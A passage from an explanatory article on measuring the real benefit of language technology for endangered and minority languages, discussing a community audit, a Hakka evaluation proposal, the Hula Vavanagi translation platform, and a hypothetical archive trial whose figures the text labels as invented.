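4. Label each failure by type, using an agreed guide.
5. Have community evaluators settle disagreements, record their reasons and decide what needs repair.

For Yoruba, evaluators would also check the tones. The audit allows for "productive non-recognition", where a community prefers that software not recognise or record certain speech, for instance because of cultural rules about who may hear it. An ordinary benchmark would count this as an error.

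Cunningham and colleagues report no trial of the audit. Mistrust will probably be the hardest part of it to interpret, because people may abandon a phone line over a bad connection or avoid an accurate system because they reasonably fear surveillance. A company that counts every fall in mistrust as progress could also improve its result through advertising alone.

Chang's October proposal for Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, adds separate results for each variety, checks on whether answers rest on suitable sources, a working process for corrections, and checks for standardisation that users did not request. The last check responds to a study of more than 880,000 texts, in which language models kept the main content when rewriting but made the writing less diverse. Those texts were not in Hakka, so the same effect in Hakka is only a possibility.

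One of Chang's measures is the share of local features that survive rewriting. If a model rewrites 100 Hakka sentences, 40 of which contain one local word each, and keeps 20 of those words, its retention is 50%. Chang warns against counting sentences with no local features as successes. In this example, counting the other 60 sentences would raise the figure to 80%.

Chang also distinguishes what developers build from what happens afterwards. "Cultural grounding" includes varied data, reliable sources and community authority. "Re-centering" means that people gain access to the language, complete tasks in it, take part and create new material. Without this distinction, a company could count a Hakka menu as proof that people use Hakka. Chang offers definitions and eight predictions, but there is no data yet to test them.

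### Vavanagi, a platform run by Hula speakers

*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a project that already uses several of these measures. The project is for Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea's Central Province. Members of a WhatsApp group about the language were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build a website where people translate English sentences into Hula and record themselves. The technology has cost less than $20.

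| What Vavanagi counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 12,124 |
| Different Hula words | 9,556 |
| Translators | 77 |
| Reviewers | 4 |
| Sentences approved at the first attempt | 91% |
| Usability score, from 8 translators | 73.4 out of 100 |

The WhatsApp group's administrators review the translations. Members in the cities, who often have more money but use Hula less, pay into a prize fund for translators in the village. The current rate is 0.10 kina per sentence, so the whole collection would cost about 1,212 kina. Contributions range from 10 to 100 kina, so 13 contributions of 100 kina would cover it.

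Olewale and colleagues measure community control on a five-level scale. At level 1, outsiders consult the community. At level 2, members contribute data or feedback to a project that outsiders run. At level 3, members run the daily work, but outsiders design the project. At level 4, members substantially reshape a project that outsiders started. At level 5, the community starts, designs and runs the project and governs its data. The team itself rated Vavanagi at level 5, and the scale leaves out some practical dependencies. Vavanagi's data sit in a commercial cloud database, and a single administrator imports the English sentences and exports the results.

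The counts measure how much was produced, not whether anyone speaks more Hula or has learned any. Reviewers noticed many loanwords from Tok Pisin, a national language, and said that village teenagers often speak it among themselves even though they understand their parents' Hula. The twelve thousand sentences may do nothing to change which language the teenagers use. The 91% approval rate could reflect good translations or lenient reviewers, and the eight people who rated the site may have been among the keenest. Translation and speech recognition models are still at the planning stage.

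The group could fill part of this gap with a small study. Many members who have lost touch with Hula want to reconnect with it. A dozen of them could each record a short conversation with an elder now and another in a year, and the reviewers could judge the recordings without knowing which came first.

### A plan for an imagined archive

A hypothetical archive holds 200 hours of interviews in a language with two dialects and four fluent elders. Visitors find recordings through a card catalogue. A developer offers software that transcribes the English on the tapes and makes it searchable, much as San and colleagues did for Muruwari. A committee of community members has to decide whether to keep the software.

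The committee picks ten real requests from the visitors' book and recruits 12 people, four of them from the smaller dialect's area. Six people use the catalogue to search for recordings that answer the first five requests, and the software for the other five. The remaining six do the reverse. A search succeeds if the person finds a useful passage within 15 minutes. The committee writes down its rules before the trial starts. All the figures are invented.

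| Measure | Catalogue | Software | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful searches, out of 60 | 24 | 39 | Keep only if at least 9 higher |
| Successful searches, smaller dialect, out of 20 | 9 | 10 | Repair before release if lower |
| Elders' time on the project | None | 14 hours | Stop at 20 hours |
| Restricted passages played to the wrong person | 0 | 0 | Stop at one |
| Searches per month, a year later | 10 | 18 | Close if below 10 |

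The success rate rises from 40% to 65%. If the searches were independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42 percentage points, and the uncertainty is greater because the same 12 people and ten requests recur. The software meets the committee's rule, but nearly all the improvement comes from people in the larger dialect's area, whose successful searches rise from 15 to 29 out of 40.

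An accuracy score is useful here for deciding what to fix. If the recogniser makes more errors on tapes from the smaller dialect's area, further training may help. If its transcripts of those tapes are equally accurate, people there may use different place names from those on the tapes, and a list of alternative names would help more.

The fact that the 60 searches exposed no restricted passages offers little reassurance. Even if one search in 20 exposed a restricted passage, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 60 searches. The committee therefore keeps restricted tapes out of the index. If the committee later shuts down the software, the developer must hand over the transcripts in a format other programs can read.

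### Objections to measuring benefit

A trial like this does not necessarily take longer than building a benchmark. The 120 searches take at most 30 hours, while transcribing one hour of an endangered language for a test set can take 40. But a developer can reuse the test set, whereas the archive would need new searches for every system. It therefore makes sense to try only the one or two most accurate systems with people.

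Benefit is harder to measure in small groups. Reiter describes a driving app that six people tried for a month with inconclusive results, and many language projects have no more users than that. Having each person try both methods helps, because it reduces the effect of differences between people. A detailed account of what each person did can also reveal a problem that an average would hide, as it did with the Kunwok app.

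Benefit measures are also hard to compare across languages. A 65% success rate in one archive means little beside 65% in another with different tapes and requests. This isn't a problem for the committee, which is choosing between its own catalogue and one piece of software, but it is for a funder comparing 50 applications. Reiter reports a colleague's view that the field needs user studies, qualitative work and impact studies as well as benchmarks, and a funder is a good example of someone who needs the benchmarks.

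Early results may reflect novelty. If the archive's software attracted 45 searches in its first month and 18 in its twelfth, the later figure would be a better guide to lasting use. But over a year it becomes harder to tell whether an app or something else, such as a new teacher, led more pupils to speak the language. *NLG Evaluation* lists several designs for impact studies, including randomised trials and before-and-after comparisons. Two schools could also take turns using the app, one in spring and the other in autumn, so that each serves as a comparison for the other and neither misses out.

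The most serious objection is the burden on elders, because the people best able to judge a tool often have the least time to spare. Replacing elders with outsiders also has a drawback. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), on auditing AI with educators in Hawaiʻi, notes that auditors often miss harms when they lack the necessary cultural knowledge or lived experience. The archive's plan reduces the burden by having younger people do the searches and capping the elders' hours. The Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq and Maliseet project let speakers record at home instead of travelling to a university laboratory.

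People can raise any measure without providing the benefit it is meant to track. Paying translators per sentence encourages speed, which is one reason Vavanagi needs reviewers. A developer judged on time saved could hide the warnings that make linguists stop and check, and one judged on monthly searches could raise the count by sending repeated reminders. It helps to use several measures and have someone other than the developer collect them. Letting speakers reject a system despite its scores helps more, as when Māori language specialists refused to release a recogniser with a better score.
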